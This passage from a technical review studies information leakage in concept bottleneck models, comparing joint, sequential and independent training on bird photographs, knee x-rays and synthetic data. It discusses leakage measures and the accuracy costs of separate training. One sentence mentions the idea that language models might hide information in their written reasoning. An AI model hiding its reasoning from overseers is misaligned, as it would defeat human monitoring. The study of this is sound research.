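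The researcher then trained two joint models separately and, partway through, began sending each encoder's concepts to the other model's head half of the time. Loss and accuracy on validation photographs barely changed, although the researcher had expected the extra information to take a different form in each model, so that swapping would disrupt it. Further measurements showed that, even before any swapping, each head performed about as well on the other encoder's concepts as on those from its own encoder. The two models had encoded the extra information in the scores in much the same way.

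The pretrained network probably explains this. In the tail example, training settles on whichever code has a slight advantage at the start. If the pretrained network already represents short-tailed birds as slightly less black-winged, two encoders built on it start with the same small difference, and training enlarges it in the same direction in both.

Training one model with 50% dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in a layer, made heads somewhat worse at reading the other model's concepts, though they still did far better than a sequential model. Changing λ had a larger effect. Heads read concepts best from encoders trained with a similar λ, and accuracy fell fairly smoothly as the difference in λ grew. The codes stayed fairly similar for λ between about 2 and 5.

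The researcher tried to prevent a private code by training one head on the outputs of two different encoders. Even when the encoders' λ values were as far apart as 0.1 and 10, these heads had the same trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on true concepts as heads trained with a single encoder. A small classifier could tell which of two encoders had produced a list of concepts 82% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a head can learn to decode each encoder's outputs differently.

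### Where the extra information gathered

The researcher also compared the joint encoders' scores with those of a sequential encoder. The scores differed most for low-entropy concepts, those nearly always absent or nearly always present. The correlation between a concept's entropy and the difference in scores was consistently negative, though its strength varied considerably between models.

The shape of the concept loss is one reason the shared code may use rare attributes. A small shift in a concept's logit raises the loss in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the concept's correct probability. This factor is 0.25 for an attribute with a probability of 50% and about 0.01 for one with a probability of 1%, so the same shift raises the loss about 1/25 as much for the rare attribute. A rare attribute's score also normally varies little, so a change that encodes extra information is easier to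 detect.

This evidence is indirect because the study measured how far the scores had moved, not how much information they contained about the species. Removing the low-entropy scores and retraining the head would have been a more direct test.

### Why freezing the head may not stop leakage

One possible remedy for co-adaptation is to train the head on true concepts, freeze it, and only then let the task loss adjust the encoder. Because the frozen head can't learn a new code, the encoder should have to use the concepts as intended.

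One of the 2023 results counts against this. A sequential head predicted species better from the joint encoders' concepts than from those of the encoder it was trained with, although it had not been trained on the joint encoders' outputs. The head could use the extra information without learning a new way to interpret the concepts, because the joint encoders had changed when each concept turned on in ways that suited the head's existing interpretation.

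Suppose a gull's beak isn't visible in a photograph, so the annotator doesn't mark it as hooked. An encoder that recognises the gull from its other features can still raise the "hooked beak" score. Any reasonable head already links hooked beaks with gulls, so its prediction improves without any change to its weights. The score now carries information about the species that the beak label lacks.

The gradient passes through a frozen head just as it does through one that is still learning, so the wing scores of the crow and the raven would still move apart.

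Freezing the head blocks codes that it would have to learn to read. A head trained on true concepts has learned nothing about how wing scores vary among birds that all have black wings, so it is unlikely to decode information about their tails from tiny differences in those scores. Once frozen, it also can't develop the very large weights that would make such small differences useful. Freezing should therefore reduce leakage but not eliminate it.

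The researcher inferred that retraining the encoder against a frozen head would raise accuracy, but didn't run that experiment. The comparison with the sequential head also used training photographs. Joint encoders may have memorised some of those labels, so the advantage could be smaller on new birds. Bortolotti and colleagues' parity results give firmer evidence on a related point, as the concept score reached only 0.43 even with the correct rule fixed in the head from the start. However, those models had no concept labels to constrain what each concept meant.

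### How far the bird results reach

The shared codes seemed to depend on pretraining. When the researcher trained two Inception v3 networks from scratch, their heads could not use each other's concepts in the same way. But these networks were also much less accurate than the pretrained ones, so the cause may have been poorly learned concepts rather than the lack of pretraining. Pretrained networks with different architectures would have been a better comparison, and the researcher planned to try them next.

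The study used one dataset and one main architecture. Some comparisons stopped after 150 passes through the data, which may have understated the accuracy of the sequential models and of joint models with a large λ, because these learned more slowly. The researcher suggested that language models might converge on similar ways of hiding information in their written reasoning, but the bird models are only a distant analogy.

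In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ten joint CBMs from different random seeds on the same pretrained vision network, with λ at 1. They compared the models' concept predictions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.80 for two easily confused birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, and 0.85 for bobcats and leopards in an animal dataset. All ten models had learned from the same concept labels, so their predictions should be similar even without any leakage.

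Feng and colleagues also trained sets of models with an added penalty on similarity. The averages fell to 0.61 for the birds and 0.16 for the cats, while accuracy on both pairs rose. Joint models that share a pretrained network can therefore learn different sets of concept scores. They didn't exchange heads between models or separate the leaked information from the rest of the scores. The 2023 head-swapping result still seems to lack a published replication.

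## How much leaks under joint, sequential and independent training

If a model predicts the label better than the true concepts allow, its concept scores must carry extra information. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, applied this test to the knee x-rays from the original CBM experiments. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a "concept oracle", a head that predicts the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept. A model whose score carries only the concept should do about as well as the oracle.

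The table shows the typical error in the grade, on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Model | Best single concept | Worst single concept | Average over the ten | All ten concepts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Each error is an average over five random starts, which differed very little.

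### Joint training

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. The true value of the tenth concept alone predicts the grade with an error of 0.80, but the joint model with only this concept had an error of 0.44. Margeloiu and colleagues point out that the model passes on each concept as a real number, although the concept usually takes only a few values. The real number can therefore carry a lot of extra information about the grade.

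They kept λ at 1, as in the original experiments, and noted that the results depend on this choice. They didn't report how accurately the one-concept models predicted their concepts, so it is unclear whether the scores kept their stated meaning and also carried an additional signal, or largely turned into predictions of the grade.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a joint model with one concept missing, on a problem small enough to work out by hand. They drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, from a bell curve centred on zero and computed seven input features from them. The three concepts were whether each number is positive, and the label was whether at least two of them are. The model had concepts for x and y but not for z.

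When x and y have the same sign, they settle the label. In the other half of cases the label depends on z, and a head that knows only the first two concepts has to guess. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 75%, and its ROC-AUC can't exceed 0.875. A network that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on the two true concepts reached both values. (They put the ceiling on accuracy at about 83%, which seems to be a slip.)

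The joint model reached an AUC of 0.999. Its accuracy was above 90% for every tested λ up to 0.1, and dropped when λ was large. On average, the two true concepts leave half a bit of uncertainty about the label, and the model's two scores removed nearly all of it. Each score alone predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, so the model had spread the missing concept across both.

Leakage also appeared when no concept was missing. In a joint model with all three concepts, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6. The concepts are independent, so a score without leakage would have an AUC of 0.5.

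Mahinpei and colleagues tried two remedies within joint training. They first added a third, unlabelled position to the intermediate, hoping it would encode the missing concept, z. It predicted the sign of z with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, so it didn't reliably encode z, and in some runs it also carried information about x and y.

The other remedy was concept whitening, which removes correlations between the positions. On a digit task, each of three concepts could still be predicted from any position. One reason is that uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely.

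The three-number experiment had no sequential version to compare with. Because x, y and z are independent, representing the sign of z would do little to help an encoder trained only on the signs of x and y. The task gradient is therefore the likely cause of the leak, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

### Sequential training

Mahinpei and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether a sequential encoder's scores contain information beyond the concepts, even though the encoder receives no task gradient. The task was to classify digits as even or odd, and the two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data and kept equal numbers of even and odd digits. Both concepts were then false for every image, so a head that received the true concepts could do no better than 50% accuracy.

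They trained the encoder, froze it, and trained a head on its probabilities. The head got 69% of the test images right.

Their explanation is that a score reflects how far the input lies from the classifier's boundary between "yes" and "no". When the boundary is straight, the logit is

z = w·x + b = ‖w‖ × d

where x is the input, w and b are the learned weights, and d is the distance from the boundary, counted as positive on the "yes" side. No one trained the classifier to pass on this distance, but the probability depends on it.

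Several such scores together can determine the input. Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and two concept classifiers output z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂. A head can recover both features, since x₁ = z₁/2 and x₂ = z₂ − z₁/2. It can then predict anything the original features could predict, including things unrelated to the concepts. If the encoder rounded each score to one of two values, the scores would reveal only which of four regions the input lies in.

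On the digits, the "is 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction along which the images vary most, and the "is 5" score at −0.67. That direction alone predicts with 86% accuracy whether a digit is even.

The digit test is unusual because its training data contained no fours or fives. Every label the encoder was trained on was therefore "no", and a perfect encoder would output zero for every image. The head must have used small differences in how close the scores came to zero. Those differences would probably shrink with longer training.

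Another of their experiments avoids this difficulty because its concepts do occur. The data have two features and three mutually exclusive concepts, and the boundary between the labels cuts across the concepts. A sequential encoder picked the right concept 87.0% of the time. The accuracy on the label depended on what the head received:

| Input to the head | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
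| Encoder's scores, squeezed between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Encoder's scores, unbounded | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The encoder had barely changed the layout of the data. Three unbounded scores can easily hold two features, so the head could draw nearly the same boundary as a model that sees the features directly. Squeezing the scores doesn't necessarily destroy information, because it can be reversed, but it pushes many points close to 0 or 1, which makes them harder for the head to separate. An encoder that reduces a photograph to 112 scores has to discard much more than this one did, so we can't assume the effect is the same size for the birds.

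The x-ray results show more clearly how sequential leakage compares with joint leakage. With one concept, the sequential model's average error was about 0.05 below the oracle's, while the joint model's was 0.22 below. The sequential model had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the other. Margeloiu and colleagues describe the two as similar, but the small difference is consistent.

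Margeloiu and colleagues ran both joint and sequential training on the x-rays, and joint training gained about five times as much over the oracle as sequential training did. Parisini and colleagues write that sequential models are known to leak about as much as joint ones, but they cite Mahinpei and colleagues, who never ran both schemes on the same task.

Sequential training can still leak information through the encoder's scores. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls it a "zero-leakage protocol" because it removes the path from the task loss to the encoder. This stops the task from shaping the scores, but they still contain distances from boundaries. Whether the head gains from those distances depends on the task. The paper's method orders concepts so that a model can work with only the first few. In its bird results with the full set of 112 concepts, a standard sequential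 model reached 69.87% accuracy and an independent one 70.38%, so learning from the encoder's scores gave the head no advantage.

Margeloiu and colleagues also estimated how much each bird concept contributed to a head's predictions and compared the results with those for a head using true concepts. The agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. A sequential head can therefore also weigh concepts quite differently from a head trained on the true ones, although part of the difference may come from receiving scores instead of yes-or-no values.

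### Independent heads that receive soft predictions

An independent head trains on true concept labels, so it can't learn that a wing score of 0.85 goes with one species and 0.95 with another. But at test time it usually receives the same soft scores as a sequential head. It treats 0.85 as something between "no" and "yes", so surplus information still improves its prediction when it moves the score in the right direction.

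The x-ray experiment shows a trace of this. The independent model and the oracle use the same head and differ only in whether it receives the predicted or the true concept. The predicted concept gave a lower error than the true concept for six of the ten concepts, the same error for two and a higher error for two. The largest reduction in error was from 0.70 to 0.65.

If the head makes the best possible use of the true concept, a predicted concept can predict the grade better than the true one only if it contains extra information about the grade. For example, an encoder might give a higher score for bone spurs when the whole joint looks worn, because worn joints often have spurs. But the average advantage was only about 0.01, so the independent head made little use of any extra information.

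Independent training also doesn't ensure that an encoder uses the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues used several methods to highlight which pixels affected a bird concept. In both the joint and the independent model, the highlighted area covered the entire bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour". They caution that the highlighting methods may be unsuited to these models. But because of the majority vote, an encoder can predict wing concepts accurately just by recognising the species, however it was trained.

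### Fully hard models

Parisini and colleagues use "hard CBM" for an independent model that also rounds its predicted concepts before passing them to the head. They say such a model can't leak by definition, because it learns the concepts without the task and the rounding blocks any other information. CTL and ICL for hard models did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset they tested.

Mahinpei and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values. Each boundary defined a meaningless concept: which side of it an image fell on. The more of these concepts a head received, the better it could tell odd digits from even ones, even when the concepts were hard. Soft scores for the same concepts did better at every number of concepts, and approached the 99% that a similar network achieved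 from the pixels.

Hard concepts can reveal whether a digit is even or odd because together they narrow down where its image lies. In a plane, k straight lines create at most k(k + 1)/2 + 1 regions, which is 4 for two lines and 56 for ten. With enough regions, most contain mainly even or mainly odd digits. Makonnen and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones.

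The two claims measure leakage against different baselines. CTL subtracts what the *true* concept reveals about the label, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines task leakage the same way. In the random-concept experiment, the hard values appear to be the true values, so their CTL is zero however well they predict the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues instead count as leakage any information beyond what a person would take the concepts to mean, and random boundaries mean nothing to a person. This information comes from the choice of concepts, so no training scheme can remove it.

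Even with the true concept as the baseline, a hard model can still leak. Suppose a dataset has two equally common bird species, and one of the concepts is whether the bird was singing, taken from field notes. The notes record singing for 60% of birds of the first species and 40% of birds of the second. The photographs can't show singing, but they clearly show the species.

An encoder trained only to predict singing will learn to output 0.6 for the first species and 0.4 for the second. Rounding turns these into "yes" and "no", which identifies the species perfectly. The rounded prediction therefore carries a full bit about the species, while the true concept carries only about 0.03 bits. A head trained on true concepts will link "yes" with the first species, so the whole model is always right, although the same head would be right only 60% of the time if given true concepts. The model leaks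 almost a full bit even though the encoder receives no task gradient, the predictions are rounded, and the head is never trained on them.

This can happen when the input shows the label more clearly than it shows the concept. In most of the datasets that Parisini and colleagues used, the input largely determines the concepts, which may be why their hard models scored near zero.

### What makes joint models leak more

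Parisini and colleagues ran the broadest set of leakage measurements on CBMs. They used three synthetic datasets and two real ones, and also created a version of each with concepts missing:

| Dataset | Task | Concepts | Concepts kept in the incomplete version | Accuracy from those true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | The three-number problem of Mahinpei and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 78.6% |
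| dSprites | 8 classes of simple flat shapes | 5 | 3 | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 12 classes of objects in a room | 6 | 4 | 65.5% |
| CUB | 200 bird species | 112 | 22 | 83.6% |
| HAM10K | Benign or malignant skin lesions | 18 | 10 | 84.0% |

With the full concept sets, heads trained on true concepts reached 99.9% or more on every dataset.

They first checked whether their leakage scores predict how models respond to interventions. For each model, they replaced every predicted concept with its true value and measured how far the head's accuracy fell below that of a head trained on true concepts. They compared only joint models because an independent model's loss on this measure is zero by construction, as long as its training succeeds.

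CTL had a statistically significant correlation with this loss in all eight cases they tested, which included two versions of each synthetic dataset, one with weakly and one with strongly related concepts. The correlation ranged from 0.49 on HAM10K to 0.84 on 3dshapes. For ICL, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five of the eight cases. On HAM10K, the only medical dataset, CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models.

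Some models with the same accuracy responded very differently to intervention. Two joint models on 3dshapes differed only in λ, and both had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. When Parisini and colleagues intervened by supplying the true concepts, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the model with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points.

They identify weak concept supervision (a low λ) as one of four main causes of leakage. Very high values of λ also caused problems. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy when λ was 10 or more, and on 3dshapes, leakage rose again in soft models. They therefore recommend using CTL and ICL to find a middle range for λ.

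Another cause of leakage is an encoding that can express more than the concept needs. Models that passed on logits had a higher minimum leakage than models that passed on probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. Since a probability and its logit contain the same information, the difference must come from what the encoders learned when their heads took logits as input, or from errors in estimating the scores. When λ was low, both kinds of model leaked heavily and about equally.

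Missing concepts had the most consistent effect. Parisini and colleagues trained soft joint models on the complete and incomplete versions of all five datasets, at low, medium and high λ. The models with missing concepts leaked more in 14 of the 15 comparisons, meaning that at least one of CTL and ICL was clearly higher and the other was not clearly lower. At low λ, these models were about as accurate as those with complete concept sets, because leakage made up for the missing concepts. At high λ, their accuracy fell.

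The last cause of leakage is a head that is too simple for the rule connecting concepts to labels. The researchers added terms to the rules of the three synthetic datasets so that linear heads given the true concepts reached only 68.7%, 80.7% and 85.9%. Across the three datasets and three values of λ, models whose heads were too simple leaked more in seven of the nine comparisons. Increasing λ usually didn't remove the extra leakage.

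Of these three tests, the one on TabularToy is doubtful. In the new rule as printed in the paper, the label is "yes" when the third concept and at least one of the other two hold. A linear head can represent this rule by giving the third concept twice the weight of each of the others, so something else must explain the head's low accuracy. The other two datasets don't depend on this rule.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure mainly on artificial concept scores to which they had added a known amount of extra information. Their estimates generally fell as they reduced that amount, most reliably when the classifier was XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. In a preliminary test on soft joint models, the measure also responded to λ as they expected. These experiments support the measure but don't compare training schemes.

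### Measurements from 2026

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares independent and joint models on news articles, short texts, and bird photographs with written descriptions. All the models started from CLIP, a pretrained network that handles both images and text. These are the CTL scores with the smaller version of CLIP:

| Dataset | Independent | Label-free CBM (joint) | CT-CBM (joint) |
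|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.028 | 0.212 | 0.244 |
| DBpedia | 0.027 | 0.383 | 0.448 |
| N24News | 0.027 | 0.388 | 0.377 |
| CUB, 15 species | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.029 |

On the first three datasets, the joint models leaked roughly 8 to 17 times as much as the independent ones. On the bird dataset the difference was much smaller, and one of the joint models leaked slightly less. The independent models' leakage scores are above zero, as expected for models that pass on real-valued concept scores.

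The joint models differ from the independent ones in more than their training scheme. The label-free model uses a different concept loss and predicts the concepts very poorly. CT-CBM selects a subset of the concepts and, during training, has a side channel that absorbs information the concepts miss. A separate experiment in the same paper, on N24News, gives a closer comparison. Joint models with an ordinary concept loss and no leakage penalty had a CTL of 0.279, about ten times the independent model's 0.027.

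With the larger version of CLIP, the independent model has a CTL of 0.922 on AG News, while its other scores are all below 0.05. The 0.922 is probably a misprint. AG News has four categories, so at that score each concept would carry at least 1.8 of the 2 bits needed to identify the category. Any two concepts would then have to share a lot of information, but the same model's ICL is only 0.004. However, the paper's average ranking of the methods seems to include the high value.

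The "true" concepts on N24News also come from models. A language model proposed the concepts, and two other networks scored how closely each text or image matched them. If these scores already reflect the news category, CTL treats that information as part of the true concepts and subtracts it.

*Measuring What Matters* tested whether heads depend on the exact values of the scores. The task was to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. In one version, CLIP labelled the concepts, and a CBM trained on these labels classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. Its accuracy fell to 53.6% after the researchers corrected all the concepts it was unsure about.

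To find out why, they rounded the models' concept scores to yes or no. This changed none of the models' answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell about as much as it had with the corrections. They concluded that the models relied on information in the scores beyond the yes-or-no answers. They saw the same drop on two real datasets. However, when the concepts came from the true labelling rule, corrections raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

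The CBM they used with automatic concepts follows a design that, according to Parisini and colleagues, trains its head sequentially on frozen scores. If so, a sequential head can depend heavily on surplus information. But besides removing leakage, rounding discards legitimate uncertainty about a concept and gives the head extreme values that it may rarely have seen in training. Retraining the head on rounded scores would show how much of the drop comes from lost information.

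### Which comparisons isolate the training scheme

Most of these studies change the form of the concepts along with the training scheme, or test only one scheme:

| Study | Schemes | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Margeloiu and colleagues, x-rays | Joint, sequential, independent | Little: all three pass on real-valued scores |
| Mahinpei and colleagues, three numbers | Joint only | The comparison is a head on true yes-or-no concepts |
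| Mahinpei and colleagues, digits and two-feature data | Sequential only | The comparison is true concepts |
| Parisini and colleagues | Joint, independent | Joint models pass on soft scores or logits, independent ones hard values |
| *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* | Joint, independent | Concept losses, concept sets and some of the heads |
| *Measuring What Matters* | Not compared | Model designs and sources of concepts |

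The difference Parisini and colleagues find between soft joint models and hard independent ones therefore reflects both the task gradient and rounding. Their experiments on the four causes are less confounded because they compare joint models with each other.

The x-ray experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the training scheme, but each of its models used only one concept, an extreme case of an incomplete set. With all ten concepts, the three schemes had nearly the same error, between 0.42 and 0.44. The oracle, given the true concepts, had an error of 0.16. Beating it no longer works as a test for leakage, because errors in predicting the concepts from the x-rays could hide any benefit from leaked information. Measuring CTL on the ten-concept models, with soft and rounded scores under each scheme, would separate that benefit from the prediction errors.

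## What separate training costs in accuracy

With all ten x-ray concepts, the three schemes made almost the same error, so training the components separately cost very little on that task. The birds gave a different result in the original experiments. Koh and colleagues compared the schemes with each other and with a standard network, which has the same layers but ignores the concept labels:

| Model | Birds given the wrong species | Error in the x-ray grade |
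|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The x-ray column gives the root mean square error on the scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, the joint model's lead of about 4 percentage points is larger than the variation between training runs. On the x-rays, the independent model's error was 0.017 higher, which is within that variation.

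The joint bird model also had the lowest concept error. Its λ of 0.01 came from a search for high task accuracy, which favours the joint model somewhat. On the x-rays, the joint model's concept error was slightly higher than the other two models', at 0.543 against 0.527 and 0.529.

The accuracy lead on the bird photographs disappeared when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In testing, they shuffled the pairing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, the sequential model 49.6%, and the joint and independent models 48.2% each. This is one artificial test, but it suggests that some of the accuracy gained from the task gradient depends on regularities that may not hold elsewhere.

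### What happens when a person supplies true concepts

The figures in the table are for models whose predicted concepts nobody has corrected. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones in a fixed order, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on validation data. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two before the corrections and more accurate by the end. Margeloiu and colleagues' concept oracle, which had an error of 0.16, gives a rough idea of how much correction helps. Having ten correct concepts reduces the error by far more than the 0.017 that separates the schemes without them.

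On the bird data, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups at random. The independent model again gained more than the sequential and joint models. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same "true" concepts.

Part of the joint bird model's lead also depended on passing logits to the head. The joint model whose head received probabilities got the species wrong 22.4% of the time without corrections, so its lead over the sequential model was 1.9 points instead of 4.4. Koh and colleagues suspected that squeezing the scores between 0 and 1 made training harder. They didn't report a sequential model that used probabilities, so it's unclear how much of the difference is specific to joint training.

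A head that has learned from predicted concepts can do badly when given a mixture of predicted and true ones. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reports an example from a model with several heads, each of which reads a different number of concepts. After the researchers corrected the first 32 bird concepts, the head that reads only those 32 was right 98.46% of the time. The head that reads all 112 received the same 32 corrected concepts plus 80 soft predictions, but was right only 91.92% of the time.

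When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer x-ray head with a linear one, the accuracy without corrections hardly changed, but corrections helped less. They could not explain why.

### Three sources of the cost

Separate training can reduce accuracy because the concepts leave out information the task needs, because the head is trained on cleaner concepts than it later receives, or because the encoder gets no training signal about which of its errors affect the task.

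Only leakage can make up for missing information. An independent head recovers little of that information. A sequential head can recover whatever remains in the encoder's scores, as in the two-feature problem of Mahinpei and colleagues. Joint training can make the encoder add more of it to the scores.

The mismatch between training and use can reduce accuracy even with a complete concept set. Suppose there are two equally common species, one with black wings and a hooked beak and the other with neither. Each true concept identifies the species perfectly, so an independent head's training gives it no basis for weighting one more heavily than the other, even though the encoder predicts the wings correctly 95% of the time and the beak only 60%.

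If the encoder passes on yes-or-no values and its errors are unrelated, both concepts are right in 57% of photographs and they disagree in 41%. A head that weighs them equally can only toss a coin when they disagree, so its accuracy is

0.57 + 0.41/2 = 0.775

A sequential head sees during training that the beak predictions are unreliable and follows the wings, which gives 95%.

Soft concepts can reduce this loss of accuracy without retraining. If the encoder gives 0.95 or 0.05 for the wings but only 0.6 or 0.4 for the beak, the independent head can add the two scores and the wing score will determine the prediction, because the scores already reflect how reliable each concept is. This may be why the independent and sequential bird models of Koh and colleagues did equally well.

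Sequential training doesn't always remove all of the mismatch either. The head learns from the encoder's outputs on the training photographs, which the encoder has already seen with their true concepts. The outputs are usually worse on new photographs. Zhang and colleagues, who trained their bird models sequentially, note that accuracy on CUB is much lower on test data than on training data.

The remaining cost comes from the encoder's priorities. The concept loss counts an error in leg colour as much as an error in wing colour, whether or not either affects the answer. Suppose the label depends only on the wings, and an encoder of limited size can end up in one of two states:

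| Encoder | Wing errors | Leg errors | Sum of concept errors | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even effort | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| More effort on wings | 2% | 10% | 12% | 2% |

If these error rates are the losses, independent and sequential training lead to the even effort, because its concept errors are lower. Joint training adds the label errors, so the loss is 0.05 + 0.10λ for the even effort and 0.02 + 0.12λ for the effort on wings. The effort on wings has the lower loss whenever λ is below 1.5.

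The joint encoder is more accurate here without any leakage. Its wing score still means only "black wings". A joint model's lead in accuracy therefore does not measure how much it leaks.

The schemes deal with the three costs as follows:

| Cost | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the concepts | Mostly remains | Recovers what the scores happen to contain | Can add it to the scores |
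| Head trained on cleaner concepts than it receives | Remains, though soft scores reduce it | Removes it, apart from the encoder's extra errors on new inputs | The same as sequential |
| Encoder unaware of which errors matter | Remains | Remains | Can remove it |

### Why the x-rays show almost no cost

Radiologists use the ten x-ray concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to assign the arthritis grade. The concepts therefore leave out little information about the grade, as the oracle's error of 0.16 confirms. Most of the error in the full models comes from predicting the concepts from the x-ray. The task gradient did not reduce that error, since the joint and sequential models both ended at 0.418.

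The way the data was prepared also made the grade easier to predict from the concepts. The original scale had five grades. Radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in patients who reached at least grade 2 in one knee at some point, and Koh and colleagues set these concepts to zero for everyone else. The concepts then couldn't distinguish most x-rays of grade 0 from those of grade 1, so the researchers merged the two grades. This removed a distinction that a standard network might have learned but a concept bottleneck could not.

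When concepts are missing, separate training does reduce accuracy on the same x-rays. The one-concept models of Margeloiu and colleagues were clearly more accurate when trained jointly than when trained sequentially. The difference was small in the original benchmark because its concept list was good, and it would not stay small with a poor list.

All three concept models had a lower average error than the standard network on the x-rays, although the independent model's advantage was within the variation between runs. Concept labels give the encoder ten pieces of information about each x-ray instead of one. The sequential model did as well with about a quarter of the training data as the standard network did with all of it.

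Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case in which this happens. The input has d features, the k concepts are linear functions of the input plus noise, and the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. They compared the excess error of an independent model, meaning the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, with that of a model that predicts the label directly. With many training examples,

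excess error of independent model / excess error of direct model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the label and σ_C² is the variance of the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and σ_C² a tenth of σ_Y², the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1, or 0.1, so separate training is much better than direct prediction. But the calculation assumes that the label depends on the input only through the listed concepts.

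### How the bird labels hide the cost

The x-ray concepts describe individual x-rays, while the concepts in the usual CUB benchmark describe whole species. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) explains the difference with playing cards. If the classes are single cards, every "two of hearts" has the concepts "two" and "hearts". If the classes are poker hands, two straight flushes can contain different cards, so the concepts have to describe each hand separately.

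CUB's majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, which hides the accuracy lost to separate training in two ways. First, the concept set is complete, meaning that the concepts are enough to identify the species. Second, as explained earlier, an encoder can predict the concepts by recognising the species. Training on the concept loss therefore teaches the encoder much of what a species loss would, without any task gradient.

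*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the voted labels with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, or about 84% when only the annotations that the crowdworkers were sure of were kept. Disagreements arise because a leg or tail is out of sight, because males and females of a species look different, or because the single crowdworker who annotated the photograph made a mistake. An encoder that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore match the voted labels about 82% of the time, whereas bird models routinely exceed 90%.

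Saralajew and colleagues also trained heads directly on the true concepts of each photograph. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time. They don't treat this as a firm upper limit, because the annotations contain errors and yes-or-no labels can't record degrees of a colour. Still, a joint model reached 58.2% when trained on the same per-photograph labels and 72.6% when trained on the voted labels.

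In one test of where an encoder finds its evidence, they used a network that scores each concept from a small patch of the photograph, 33 pixels on a side, and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay near the right part of the bird. With voted labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of the head concepts they checked but only 18% of the body concepts. The encoder was often predicting the colour of the body from the head, which is a good guide to the species. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

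Separate training also reduced accuracy once the encoder was restricted to patches, even with voted labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained encoders on concepts alone, froze them and fitted a linear head to the scores, which amounts to sequential training. Species accuracy was 72% when the encoder's input covered the whole bird and 43% when it was limited to 33-pixel patches. Adding the task gradient when training the patch encoder raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

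The whole-bird encoder had probably recovered most of the species information by itself, which left less for the task gradient to add. However, the encoders differ in more than their field of view. The patch encoders also predicted the concepts less accurately, which accounts for some of the fall from 72% to 43%, and the researchers caution against treating the series as an exact breakdown of causes.

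The voted labels do not hide the whole accuracy cost of separate training, since joint training still gained 4 points in the original benchmark. Suppose two similar species share 110 of the 112 concept values. An encoder that confuses them gets only two concepts wrong, so the concept loss penalizes the confusion only slightly, while the task loss treats it as a complete error. Joint training therefore puts more weight on telling similar species apart, and a better guess at the species also improves the predictions of the voted concepts. This would explain why the joint model of Koh and colleagues had the lowest concept error on the birds but not on the x-rays.

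With per-photograph labels, separate training can reduce accuracy much more. In the informal 2023 study of head swapping, joint training was about 30 points more accurate than sequential training.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained the same architecture in all three ways on CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2). AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 yes-or-no concepts. On AwA2, the joint model was right 88.8% of the time and the independent model 86.45%, so separate training lowered accuracy by a little over 2 percentage points.

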